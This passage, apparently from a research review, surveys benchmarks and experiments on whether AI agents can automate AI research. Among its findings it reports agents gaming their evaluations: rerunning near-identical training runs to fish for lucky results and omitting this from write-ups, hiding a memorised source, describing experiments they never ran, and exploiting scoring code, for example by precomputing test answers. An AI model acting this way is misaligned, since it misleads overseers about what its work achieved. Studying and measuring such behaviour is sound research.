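A program can generate such tasks in enormous numbers. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a generator called DiscoGen. Each task specifies an area of machine learning, the parts of the code that the agent may rewrite, some datasets for developing a method and others, hidden from the agent, for testing it. If an area has m rewritable parts, d datasets and b versions of its code, the number of tasks is usually

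N = 6b (2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

The 6 comes from three possible goals and two starting points. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part to rewrite. The second counts the ways to sort the datasets into development, testing and unused, with at least one each for development and testing. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two versions of the code, so

N = 6 × 2 × 7 × 50 = 4,200.

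DiscoGen covers 14 areas with 60 rewritable parts and can produce about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them belong to one area, reinforcement learning with several interacting agents, which has 17 datasets. The 4,200 language-modelling tasks all reuse the same three rewritable parts and four datasets. Working through them would give an agent good practice in recombination, but would not introduce it to kinds of problem outside the 14 areas.

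Goldie and colleagues used these tasks to revise a language model's instructions rather than to train it. They had a second model rewrite the instructions 30 times, based on the first model's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. In areas that the process had not used, the rating on hidden datasets rose from 983 with one task to 1,024 with 30, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Published papers are a more varied source. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used one agent to turn a paper into a task with an automatic score. A second agent rebuilt the paper's method from its description to provide a result to beat, and a third checked the work. This produced 210 tasks in 18 fields. But a paper qualified only if its method fitted a small compute budget, which excludes large training runs, and only 6 of the 180 tasks in the main batch were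 about machine learning. Human experts gave the tasks fairly low marks for faithfulness to the original papers, often because of simplifications that saved compute. The researchers tested existing models on the tasks but did not train on the results, so it is unknown whether practice on these tasks improves research ability.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on training. The researchers made 281 tasks, mostly from papers, in which an agent has to post-train a small language model. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions that followed sound practice and improved the small model. Fine-tuning an open 35-billion-parameter model on those sessions raised its score from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent one chip and ten hours to improve a small model. GPT-5.5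 scored 27.8 under the same conditions. Both scores are well below 51.1, the average for the developers' own post-trained versions of the small models.

Much of the gain came from reliability. The agent completed at least one training run in 15 of 28 settings before fine-tuning, and in all 28 afterwards. The sessions taught it, for instance, the established practice of checking the special token that makes a model stop writing, a detail that agents often got wrong.

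The agent remained weak on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. The largest improvements there often came from distillation, which means training the small model on a larger model's answers. None of the 324 sessions used distillation, and Gao and colleagues conclude that this kept the agent from learning the strategy. However, the agent had almost certainly read about distillation, a standard technique that appears in many papers. Its failure to use the technique is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn past methods but not the next one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used distillation in this test either, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in ten runs, so having read about a method did not guarantee that an agent would try it.

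Selecting only successful sessions also left the agent weak on difficult mathematics tasks, because few sessions on those tasks improved the small model and so few were selected. The same selection would remove most attempts at frontier problems. Reinforcement learning could let an agent find strategies that nobody demonstrated, but the controlled experiments showed that it also needs occasional successes.

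### Practice on long tasks

A research project may take days, but many training examples for agents take only a few steps. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 longer tasks from professional work and collected 2,852 records of a strong model working on them, averaging 53 steps each. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on these records and compared it with the original on four problems from RSI-Exam, a set of research tasks that reward repeated improvement. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem.

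| Problem | Original model's score | Fine-tuned model's score | Hours used by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a warehouse robot's route | 14.6 | 39.7 | 11.4 |
| Estimating seabed friction from tides | 27.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 |
| Playing the number game 2048 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 1.3 |
| Combining camera views into a 3D scene | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.2 |

The fine-tuned model won all four comparisons and used the full 12 hours each time. But each model made only one attempt per problem, so some of the differences may be due to luck. The original model also stopped early on three problems. It stopped working on the 3D scene after 12 minutes, having scored high on a measure it had designed itself. A harness that kept it working might have closed part of the gap.

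The robot problem is more informative, because both models worked for over 11 hours. On the practice cases, the original model found a solution that needed 286 button presses on average, close to the 281 needed by the fine-tuned model's final version. The original model then removed part of its method and submitted a version that needed 466. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to keep its best result and continue looking for weaknesses in it. Both habits would help in any research project.

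Reinforcement learning on shorter programming tasks can have similar effects. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 tasks written by experts raised scores on six outside tests by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On one test of software projects that take many hours, the model completed 5 of 20, up from 1 before training. On the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the original model had lost track of requirements, tested its work too narrowly or broken things that used to work, and the trained model made these mistakes less.

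Neither study provides any information about secret training runs, and none of the four RSI-Exam problems involves training a language model. Practice on long tasks gives an agent working habits that people seldom write down, but the agent would still need another source of knowledge about frontier training.

### From small practice to large runs

An agent can sometimes run an experiment that nobody has run before. This is the only way to fill the gap left by missing experiments, and it works only up to the scale the developer is willing to pay for. Beyond that scale, the agent has to rely on skills learned from smaller work.

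Some of those skills, such as making fair comparisons and fitting curves, should carry over because they are much the same at any size. A small number of records from costly experiments may also help a lot. In one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' settings, where a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems, 34 records raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.48 to 0.62. A developer could plausibly collect that many records from its larger experiments, though not from its largest runs.

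Other skills require practice on problems that small runs do not have. Llama 3.1's training, which ran on thousands of chips, stopped more than eight times a day on average. An agent that practises on one chip for ten hours may never see a hardware failure. The public logbooks describe such failures, and a developer could create artificial ones in small runs. The artificial failures would prepare an agent only for faults that somebody had thought to include.

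The published studies do not test whether records of small experiments can predict what works in large ones. Gao and colleagues' agents trained models with at most 4 billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues transferred records between five pretraining settings, all of which used models with 100 to 190 million parameters. Their experiments averaged about 65 chip-hours each, and all 2,653 together used about a sixteenth of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. A company that has trained several generations of models could run the test with its own archive, but none has published one. It could hide the records of its largest experiments, give a model the smaller ones and ask it to rank the changes that researchers tried at full size.

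## Tests that ask agents to match a research result they have not seen

Researchers outside a company can't test a model on the company's archive, but they can use published papers. In a withheld-method test, researchers choose a paper that appeared after the model's training data ended, remove the paper's method from its code, and ask an agent to improve what is left. The method is new to the model, but the researchers know from the paper that an improvement at least as large as the paper's is possible.

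A simple way to score the agent is by the share of the human gain that it recovers:

share = (agent − baseline) / (human − baseline),

where the baseline is the performance of the older method. If the older method solves 40% of problems, the paper's method 48% and the agent's method 42%, the agent has recovered a quarter of the gain.

The comparison favours the agent because it receives a question already shown to be worth asking, along with a baseline and a measure to improve. It also favours the human researchers, because the agent is compared with a published success and researchers who worked on the same question and found nothing are not counted. The advantage of the design is that a program computes the score, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* relied on the judgement of experts, including the original papers' authors.

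### A training method that two agents did not find

The most demanding of these tests is Epoch AI's InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one chip) and no internet access. The human result for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper that neither model had seen.

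SDPO is designed to learn more from failed attempts in reinforcement learning. The usual method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and gives every token in the attempt the resulting score. If one attempt in eight passes, each of its tokens scores 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Each token in the seven failures scores −0.125, including the good ones.

A failed program usually produces more information than that, such as an error message with a line number. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put this feedback into the model's prompt and had the same model go over its original answer again. The model writes nothing new in this second pass. It only recalculates how probable each token was, and the token's score is the change:

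A = log [ p(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / p(token | question, answer so far) ].

If the model gives a faulty token a probability of 60% at first and 6% with the error message in context, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the feedback doesn't change a token's probability, the score is zero. In one example, the model had written a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to exclude n. The second pass lowered the probability of the code that included n and left most of the rest unchanged.

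On 131 recent programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Its advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. SDPO is therefore a mild example of a method that looks bad when the test model is small enough, although a model with 8 billion parameters is still far from the frontier.

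The result also combines existing ideas. Distillation dates from 2015, researchers had already applied it to a model's own attempts with a stronger model as the teacher, and it was well known that models could use error messages to correct their code. So the agents did not need an idea far from published work.

The agents did not find SDPO or anything as good. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique recovered 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the share fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already had access to.

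Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. This can matter a lot when the true gain is small. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average without any change in method. That is about a fifth of the 7.6 points by which SDPO beat GRPO on the programming problems.

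The agents' transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both agents described their new mechanisms at length in the write-ups, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all of an agent's research under these conditions, which makes an agent less useful.

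InnovationEval has used only one paper so far. *ResearchGym*, from February 2026, used five, all highlighted at 2025 conferences. Its main agent ran on GPT-5, a much older model, and had three tries at each paper. The agent beat the baseline on the main measure in 1 of 15 runs and finished 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks on average.

In the successful run, the agent worked on methods for identifying which moments in a time series led a model to its prediction. It scored 0.589 on one version of the measure, well above the human method's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below even the baseline's 0.573. The benchmark averages the two, which gives an 11.5% improvement over the baseline.

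*ResearchGym* also reports scores as a fraction of the human score, which can make a failure look like a near miss. In its continual learning task, a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, which is 91% of the human method's 88.0% but below the 86.8% baseline the agent started with. As a share of the human method's gain over that baseline, the result was about −500%.

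### When the agents knew the method

Some of an agent's shortfall comes from not knowing the method, and some from not being able to make it work. Running the same model again with the paper in front of it separates the two:

human − agent = (human − agent with paper) + (agent with paper − agent without).

The first bracket measures failure of execution, since the agent already has the idea, and the second measures the effect of not knowing the idea. If claim 1 explained the whole result, the first bracket would be close to zero.

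Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper, and the agent still did not match the paper's score. Two newer models also fell short, even though their training data probably covered SDPO. That data was more recent, and the models showed signs of having memorized details of SDPO.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the two, achieved the highest score of any model. It arrived at its method by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Its write-up mentioned neither SDPO nor any other source. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. If they are right, knowing the method helped, but Astra is also a more capable model than Sol, so comparing the two cannot show how much.

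Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results, and gave up on the method, even though its training data had presumably described SDPO as successful. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, but that change contributed little to the score.

Hübotter and colleagues' experiments suggest how this can happen. In SDPO the teacher is the model itself, so it changes during training. When they let it change freely, accuracy never rose above 36.1%, which is worse than GRPO, and training eventually broke down. When they held the teacher close to its starting point, accuracy reached 50.6%. A researcher who had the central idea but missed this detail would have seen the experiment fail and might reasonably have dropped the idea. Forethought's argument about badly built versions of good methods also applies here, because a poor version of SDPO does not stand out at this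 scale.

So execution and novelty are harder to separate than the equation implies, because an agent that implements ideas badly also gets false information about which ideas are good. Some of the shortfall might come from the general difficulty of reproducing results, so it would be useful to know how well human engineers do with the same paper and chips.

*ResearchGym* includes a similar check, in which the agent received a short description of the withheld idea but no code or settings. In continual learning, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.5%, slightly less than its best run without the hint. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent planned the right method, which was to build a generator of artificial experience for the model to learn from. But the generator never produced any data, and the final score was 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline and 4,102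 for the human method. The hint did seem to help with splitting materials-science text into tokens, where the agent went from 49% of the human score in its best unaided run to 83%, still below the baseline.

The agent also proposed few distinct ideas. Across more than 20 runs on continual learning, its methods, which had names such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, all added a small set of trainable parameters and penalised changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The instructions encouraged it to search the literature for inspiration, but it rarely did.

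*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with agents' lack of knowledge in another way, by showing them the complete code of at least three human methods for each task, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. The agents then had to invent something better. The benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. After combining measures, the best human methods averaged 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest with 36.0, up from 28.1 on its first attempt, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9 and GPT-5.4 with 27.8.

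Despite these averages, Claude Opus 4.6 outscored the best human methods in optimisation and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3, and in robotics. It was far behind in time-series forecasting, with 29.8 against 42.8.

Lyu and colleagues gave agents web search, textbook theory, or the derivations and reasoning from the papers behind the human methods. Any gains were modest, and the agents could improve as much through ordinary repeated attempts. This is evidence that missing facts are not what hold agents back, at least in areas the literature covers well.

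A further experiment tested whether agents could plan small runs to learn about larger ones, which bears on claim 3. In five pretraining tasks, the normal rules allowed three full tests on a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues let the agents spend the compute from the first two tests as they liked, on up to 20 tests with models as small as 51 million parameters. Only GPT-5.4 improved. The other four agents did worse, although a good researcher should benefit from this freedom. The agents were 2026 models of an earlier generation than those in InnovationEval, and 345 million parameters is tiny, but extrapolating from small runs is the skill that research on scale-dependent methods needs most.

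### Improving on deleted code

The best results so far come from *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark that Mang, Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026. They took the code released with a paper, deleted the part containing the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write a replacement that beat the original. The 48 tasks cover 13 branches of computer science, with nine in machine learning and another six in the systems that run it.

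An agent passes only if its version beats the original by a set threshold on every measure and every hidden test case. In a video-generation task, for example, the new code must take at most 96% of the original's time and keep image quality within a narrow band. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, or 28 of the 48 tasks. The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and they all failed the same 16 tasks.

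A submission can fail under these rules and still contain an advance. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation. It failed because image quality fell outside the band on two clips.

In one task, on private information retrieval, an agent found a design quite different from the authors'. Private information retrieval lets a user read one entry of a database without the server learning which one. The user's computer (the client) keeps a compact summary of the database and must correct part of it after each lookup. To allow this correction, the server's reply in the original system, QuarterPIR, includes one value for every group of entries. The client needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal where the previous lookup went.

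An agent running Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole list with two checksums. The client already knows most of the values, and it knows the only two groups, a and b, where its own values may differ from the server's. In simplified form, the server sends

S₁ = Σ pᵢ and S₂ = Σ wᵢ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the value for group i and each wᵢ is a different fixed weight. The client subtracts the same sums over its own values. What remains is

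Δₐ + Δ_b and wₐ Δₐ + w_b Δ_b,

two equations with two unknowns, so it can solve for the correction it needs. The server learns nothing extra, because it sends the same two sums whichever groups the client cares about.

Disk arrays use the same construction to rebuild the contents of two failed disks. The agent had carried a known technique into a field where the authors had not used it, a useful and not very obvious recombination. Most agents passed this task, but no other passing version shrank the lookup nearly as much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving, so the new design did not stand out in the scores, and Mang and colleagues noticed it only by reading the code.

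### Whether the answers were in the training data

Much of the deleted code in *FrontierCS 2* was probably in the models' training data. Papers from 2025 or earlier supplied 34 of the 48 tasks, and the oldest, on automatic software testing, dates from 2008. Mang and colleagues kept the agents off the internet so that they could not download the original code, but a model could still reproduce code from its training data. They report no comparison between older and newer papers that would show how much this helped.

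Memory alone should not be enough to pass, since a perfect copy of the original would only match its score and most thresholds are higher. But an agent that remembers the original can restore it quickly and use the rest of its five hours to improve it. For many tasks, the 58% may therefore measure how well an agent improves a known design. That is a valuable research skill, but measuring it provides little evidence about claim 1.

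*FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover the findings of published papers and compares their performance on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Among tasks of similar difficulty, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 showed no consistent advantage on the older papers, which they could have seen in training. The samples were small and the cutoff dates approximate, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

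A result that is new to one model may soon be in the training data of another. The SDPO paper was new to Fable 5 but apparently not to Fable 5.1. By April 2026, three months after it came out, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) had explained the method again and combined it with GRPO, so leaving the original paper out of a model's training data would no longer be enough to keep the method hidden. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) rejected a benchmark of research ideas for a similar reason. The benchmark's papers postdated GPT-4o's training cutoff in October 2023, but ShadowMiner's own model came out in December 2025 and could have trained on them.

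Agents with web access can also find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that leaked answers on the web account for part of such agents' high scores. *ResearchGym* allowed web search but blocked 160 addresses connected with its five papers and excluded anything published after October 2024. *MLS-Bench* turned search off in its main experiments. It also lets the agent see the best reproducible method, so remembering that method brings no advantage. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that the only lasting solution is to keep building new tasks from material newer than the models.

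### Why the results differ

| Test | Tasks | What the agent sees of the human method | Feedback during the run | Best result for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | 1 | Nothing | Its own experiments, within 3,000 GPU-hours | 15% of the human gain |
| *ResearchGym* | 5 | Nothing | Its own experiments and a scoring script, usually for 12 hours | 1 of 15 runs beat the baseline |
| *MLS-Bench* | 140 | All the code | At most three tests | 36.0, against 42.6 for human methods |
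| *FrontierCS 2* | 48 | The surrounding code and the names of the deleted functions | A score for each version submitted, up to 100 on many tasks | 58% of runs passed |

The tests used different models, and the agent with the best result was among the newest, so some of the spread in results comes from newer agents being better. The tests also required agents to do quite different things.

The deletions in *FrontierCS 2* leave agents much less to work out than those in InnovationEval. In the video task, the deleted functions average each cluster of data, choose which pairs of clusters to compute and estimate the remaining pairs. The code still declares and calls these functions, so an agent can infer the outline of the original solution. InnovationEval's agents had to choose a direction from everything they might try in post-training, and *ResearchGym* checked its code for leftover hints.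 *MLS-Bench* has no deleted method for agents to restore, but they have to go beyond the best known method with only three tests.

Feedback matters too, because an agent that can submit 100 versions and see a score for each can improve step by step without a very good theory of the problem. In *FrontierCS 2*, the agent also cannot alter the judge that scores it, and the final test uses cases the agent has not seen, so picking a lucky run helps less than it would have in InnovationEval. But feedback on too few cases can mislead. When Lyu and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that got feedback on two of a task's three test settings, its scores on those two held up or improved while its score on the hidden one fell.

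Some of the headline figures are very uncertain because they rest on so few tasks. One success in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 32%, even before accounting for the fact that the 15 runs share five tasks. For *FrontierCS 2*, the equivalent range is 44% to 71%. No such range can be calculated for InnovationEval, which uses a single paper. SDPO might be unusually hard to find or unusually delicate to build, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other methods.

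The largest difference is probably how much compute an experiment takes. In *FrontierCS 2*, 32 of the 48 tasks need no GPU, and on the rest an agent has at most 15 GPU-hours for its own experiments. A typical run in the SDPO paper's tests on science questions used four chips for about six hours. At that rate, InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours would cover around 125 runs, which is not many for an agent that also has to discover that the teacher needs stabilising.

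Fable 5 did much better on a task where experiments needed very little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. The existing record was 1.98 seconds on one chip. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not beat it, but Fable 5 did. Each training run uses about 1/40,000 of the chip time of a typical run in the SDPO paper. People have written about the image task for years, so familiarity may also have helped.

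None of the four tests comes near the scale that claim 3 is about. Their designers needed methods they could verify on a modest budget, and *ResearchGym* discarded papers whose experiments did not fit on a single chip. OpenRSI, an open research community, has previewed larger tests in which agents start from a human recipe and try to improve it. One covers pretraining for models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters and would take 18,432 GPU-hours per run. That is six times InnovationEval's budget and less than 1% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3.

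## Expert review and novelty counts of agents' own research

Withheld-method tests give the agent a question, a baseline and a measure to improve. In much research nobody supplies these, and the researcher has to decide which approach to try, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up. No program can score those decisions, so people have to read what agents produce, or sort it by how new it is.

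### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, introduced shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on that question. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have learned their findings in training and cannot look them up online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

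The researchers reported the first two shadow evaluations in August 2026, using papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper was about whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality by changing its parameters. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for chips, and internet access.

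The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought its approach was new, though it built mainly on earlier work. Africa objected more to its hand-picked examples and unclear writing. Viet Nguyen was harsher about the detector paper, whose recommended method seemed to repeat a published one.

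### Failures of novelty, judgment and persistence

The agent working on the detector tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It dropped each one after small experiments and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that nothing inside such a model could support a better detector. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The attempts were sensible, and Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent tried do not work. Both reviewers noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

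The other agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

An agent that stops this early would probably do so on a familiar question too. The researchers identified five recurring failures, four with no obvious connection to novelty. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, did not start again when an approach failed, left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and forgot instructions about length and exploration time. The fifth was a lack of creativity in responding to criticism, though the researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their first conclusions.

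Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that Africa and Nguyen later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Distance from the training data could still explain this pattern. The ideas experts try first are probably more common in published text than those they reach after months of failure. An agent that knew only the more common ideas would look as if it had given up. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take an idea through to publication, three of which failed. It lists a bias towards training data among six recurring failures, together with poor scientific taste and declaring success too early. Repeating a shadow evaluation with the original paper's main idea in the prompt, as Owen and Bye did with the SDPO paper in InnovationEval, would be one way to separate these causes. If the agent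 then produced a good paper, missing ideas would be the likelier explanation.

The researchers repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. One was almost reversed, in that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did use real data in which conditions had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also reported a negative result.

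Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that an agent had written them. The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the evaluation's lead researchers are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but this did not happen with either paper.

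Bias alone probably does not explain the low grades, because the AI reviewer inside the agents' own system never recommended accepting either paper. It is less clear how people would have done under the same conditions, since the original authors had months and far more computing power, and no second human team attempted the work in six days. A fault in the harness also forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The researchers did not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

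A larger test had worse results. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that nine agents produced 135 papers on open questions from US national laboratories. None met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, in several cases because the agents described experiments they had never run. The shadow evaluations found no such fabrication in the final papers. Invented results are weak evidence of whether a question was too unfamiliar to the agent.

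### Three novel solutions out of 252

Two papers cannot show how often agents find something new. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tried to count. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program, writing code for graphics chips or training a small model. Each task starts from a correct but deliberately poor solution and allows between 2 and 12 hours. Each model made three attempts per task, and the researchers kept the best-scoring one, which left

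7 × 36 = 252 solutions.

Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these solutions into eight categories. Its input for each one was the task, the standard technique for that task, the code changes and the agent's notes. Under the main test, a solution was not novel if a competent practitioner would recognise its core idea as a known technique, however skilfully the agent had applied it. The researchers instructed the model to choose an ordinary category when in doubt. They then checked by hand every solution labelled novel and kept the label only if the idea clearly went beyond established approaches.

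The largest category was 111 solutions that combined several known improvements. Another 16 exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and only three were novel. Most of the rest adjusted settings, changed the training data, swapped in a textbook algorithm, or searched for an answer and wrote it into the code.

The three novel solutions also used familiar parts:

- GLM-5.2 combined two known constructions into a circuit that compares numbers without needing spare storage.
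- Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving, shifting the previous frame to match and correcting what was left.
- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by changing as few bits as possible, and found a few bits in its normalisation layers on which the whole network depended.

Video compression has used motion in a similar way for decades, so even the second of these could be called a transfer from another field. Under the instructions, a technique from elsewhere still counts as novel if it is not standard for the task. The checksum design that Mang and colleagues found in *FrontierCS 2* would probably have qualified. The cosine schedule might not have, since a strict judge in 2016 could have called it a new setting for the learning rate.

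The count of three is best read as a minimum. The manual check could remove false discoveries but could not recover any that the model had missed. The researchers also looked only at the best-scoring of every three attempts, so they would have missed an original idea that scored slightly below a standard one. The count also treats combinations of known techniques as ordinary, even though they can produce results that are new to the world.

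The most important missing figure is how often human solutions would count as novel. These tasks give little reason to be original. On one of them, speeding up a text-search program, an agent earned the maximum score with the textbook method of listing in advance the documents that contain each word. A human engineer with a few hours would presumably use that method too.

Each task comes with a solution written by an expert, and putting those 36 through the same process would be a cheap first check. If 10% of expert solutions were novel, the chance of finding none among 36 would be

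0.9³⁶ ≈ 2%.

If the true human share were 1.2%, the same as the agents', the chance of finding none would be about 65%. The check could therefore detect a large human advantage, but measuring a small one would require hundreds of human solutions.

The 16 solutions that exploited the scoring, eight of them by GPT-5.5, suggest that the agents could be inventive when it raised their scores. In one task, the agent had to measure how different a million pairs of strings were, as fast as possible. Claude worked out how the test program generated its random strings, recreated them during the warm-up period and calculated every answer before the clock started. This was cheating, but it was also a departure from the standard approach. A low count of novel methods therefore partly reflects what the score rewarded, and training agents harder on the same kind of score could produce more cheating instead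 of more new methods.

### Better results without new ideas

Agents can also outdo published human work without much originality. In *Automating ML for Science*, agents improved on the best published result in all 20 sets of scientific tasks, from carbon forecasting to mapping terrain on Mars. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.4% on average. Most gains came from tuning settings, enlarging models or replacing them with other standard ones. Changes based on the scientific problem were rare.

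Some of this narrowness was easy to reduce. When the researchers added short guides on finding ideas, managing experiments and stopping to review progress, Opus's average gain rose to 20.1%, and its ideas became more varied and closer to the science. Li and colleagues saw something similar with a harness found by automated search, which prompted the agent after every five saved versions to consider whether progress had stalled and whether to try a larger change. On one task the agent then rewrote its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Neither change added to the models' training data, so the models were already capable of better approaches than the ones they chose by default.

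Advice worked less well in the shadow evaluations. The instructions set aside 48 hours for exploration before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient, but both agents still settled too early. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, with little success. Without a numerical score, an agent working on an open question has to judge for itself whether it has stalled, which may explain the difference.

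The strongest counter-evidence comes from Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers, by 25.2% on average across the problems. Two AI reviewers rated the agent's papers above the average for papers accepted at leading conferences. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had also recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected, so its approval is weak evidence. The performance results are much more impressive, but an agent can beat a published result without a new idea, as *Automating ML for Science* found.

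### A community of 936 agents

In the largest comparison with human research, which finished in November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents work for twelve weeks and publish on a server built for them. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), people at 35 laboratories provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, and most of their experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

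The study compared this work with human research in two ways, and the results differ greatly in size. The first comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored both sets out of 10, with authorship hidden. The agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results.

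The second comparison covered 125 agent studies on continual learning and 166 human papers on the same subject that major conferences had accepted. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a type of problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agent had built.

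Selection probably explains part of the second gap. Conferences prefer papers with new ideas and positive results, and the agents' studies were not filtered in a comparable way. Suppose researchers submit 400 papers, of which 160 contain something new, and a conference accepts 90 of those and 10 of the others. Then 90% of the accepted papers contain something new, compared with 40% of the submissions. The agents also worked in a community where negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis.

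The first comparison avoids much of this problem but depends on AI judges that read only the text. In the same study, all 21 text-only judging set-ups tested failed a basic check using text with scrambled words, so a difference of 0.39 points from such judges is hard to interpret. The agents probably did introduce fewer new ideas than people, but neither number is a good measure of how many fewer.

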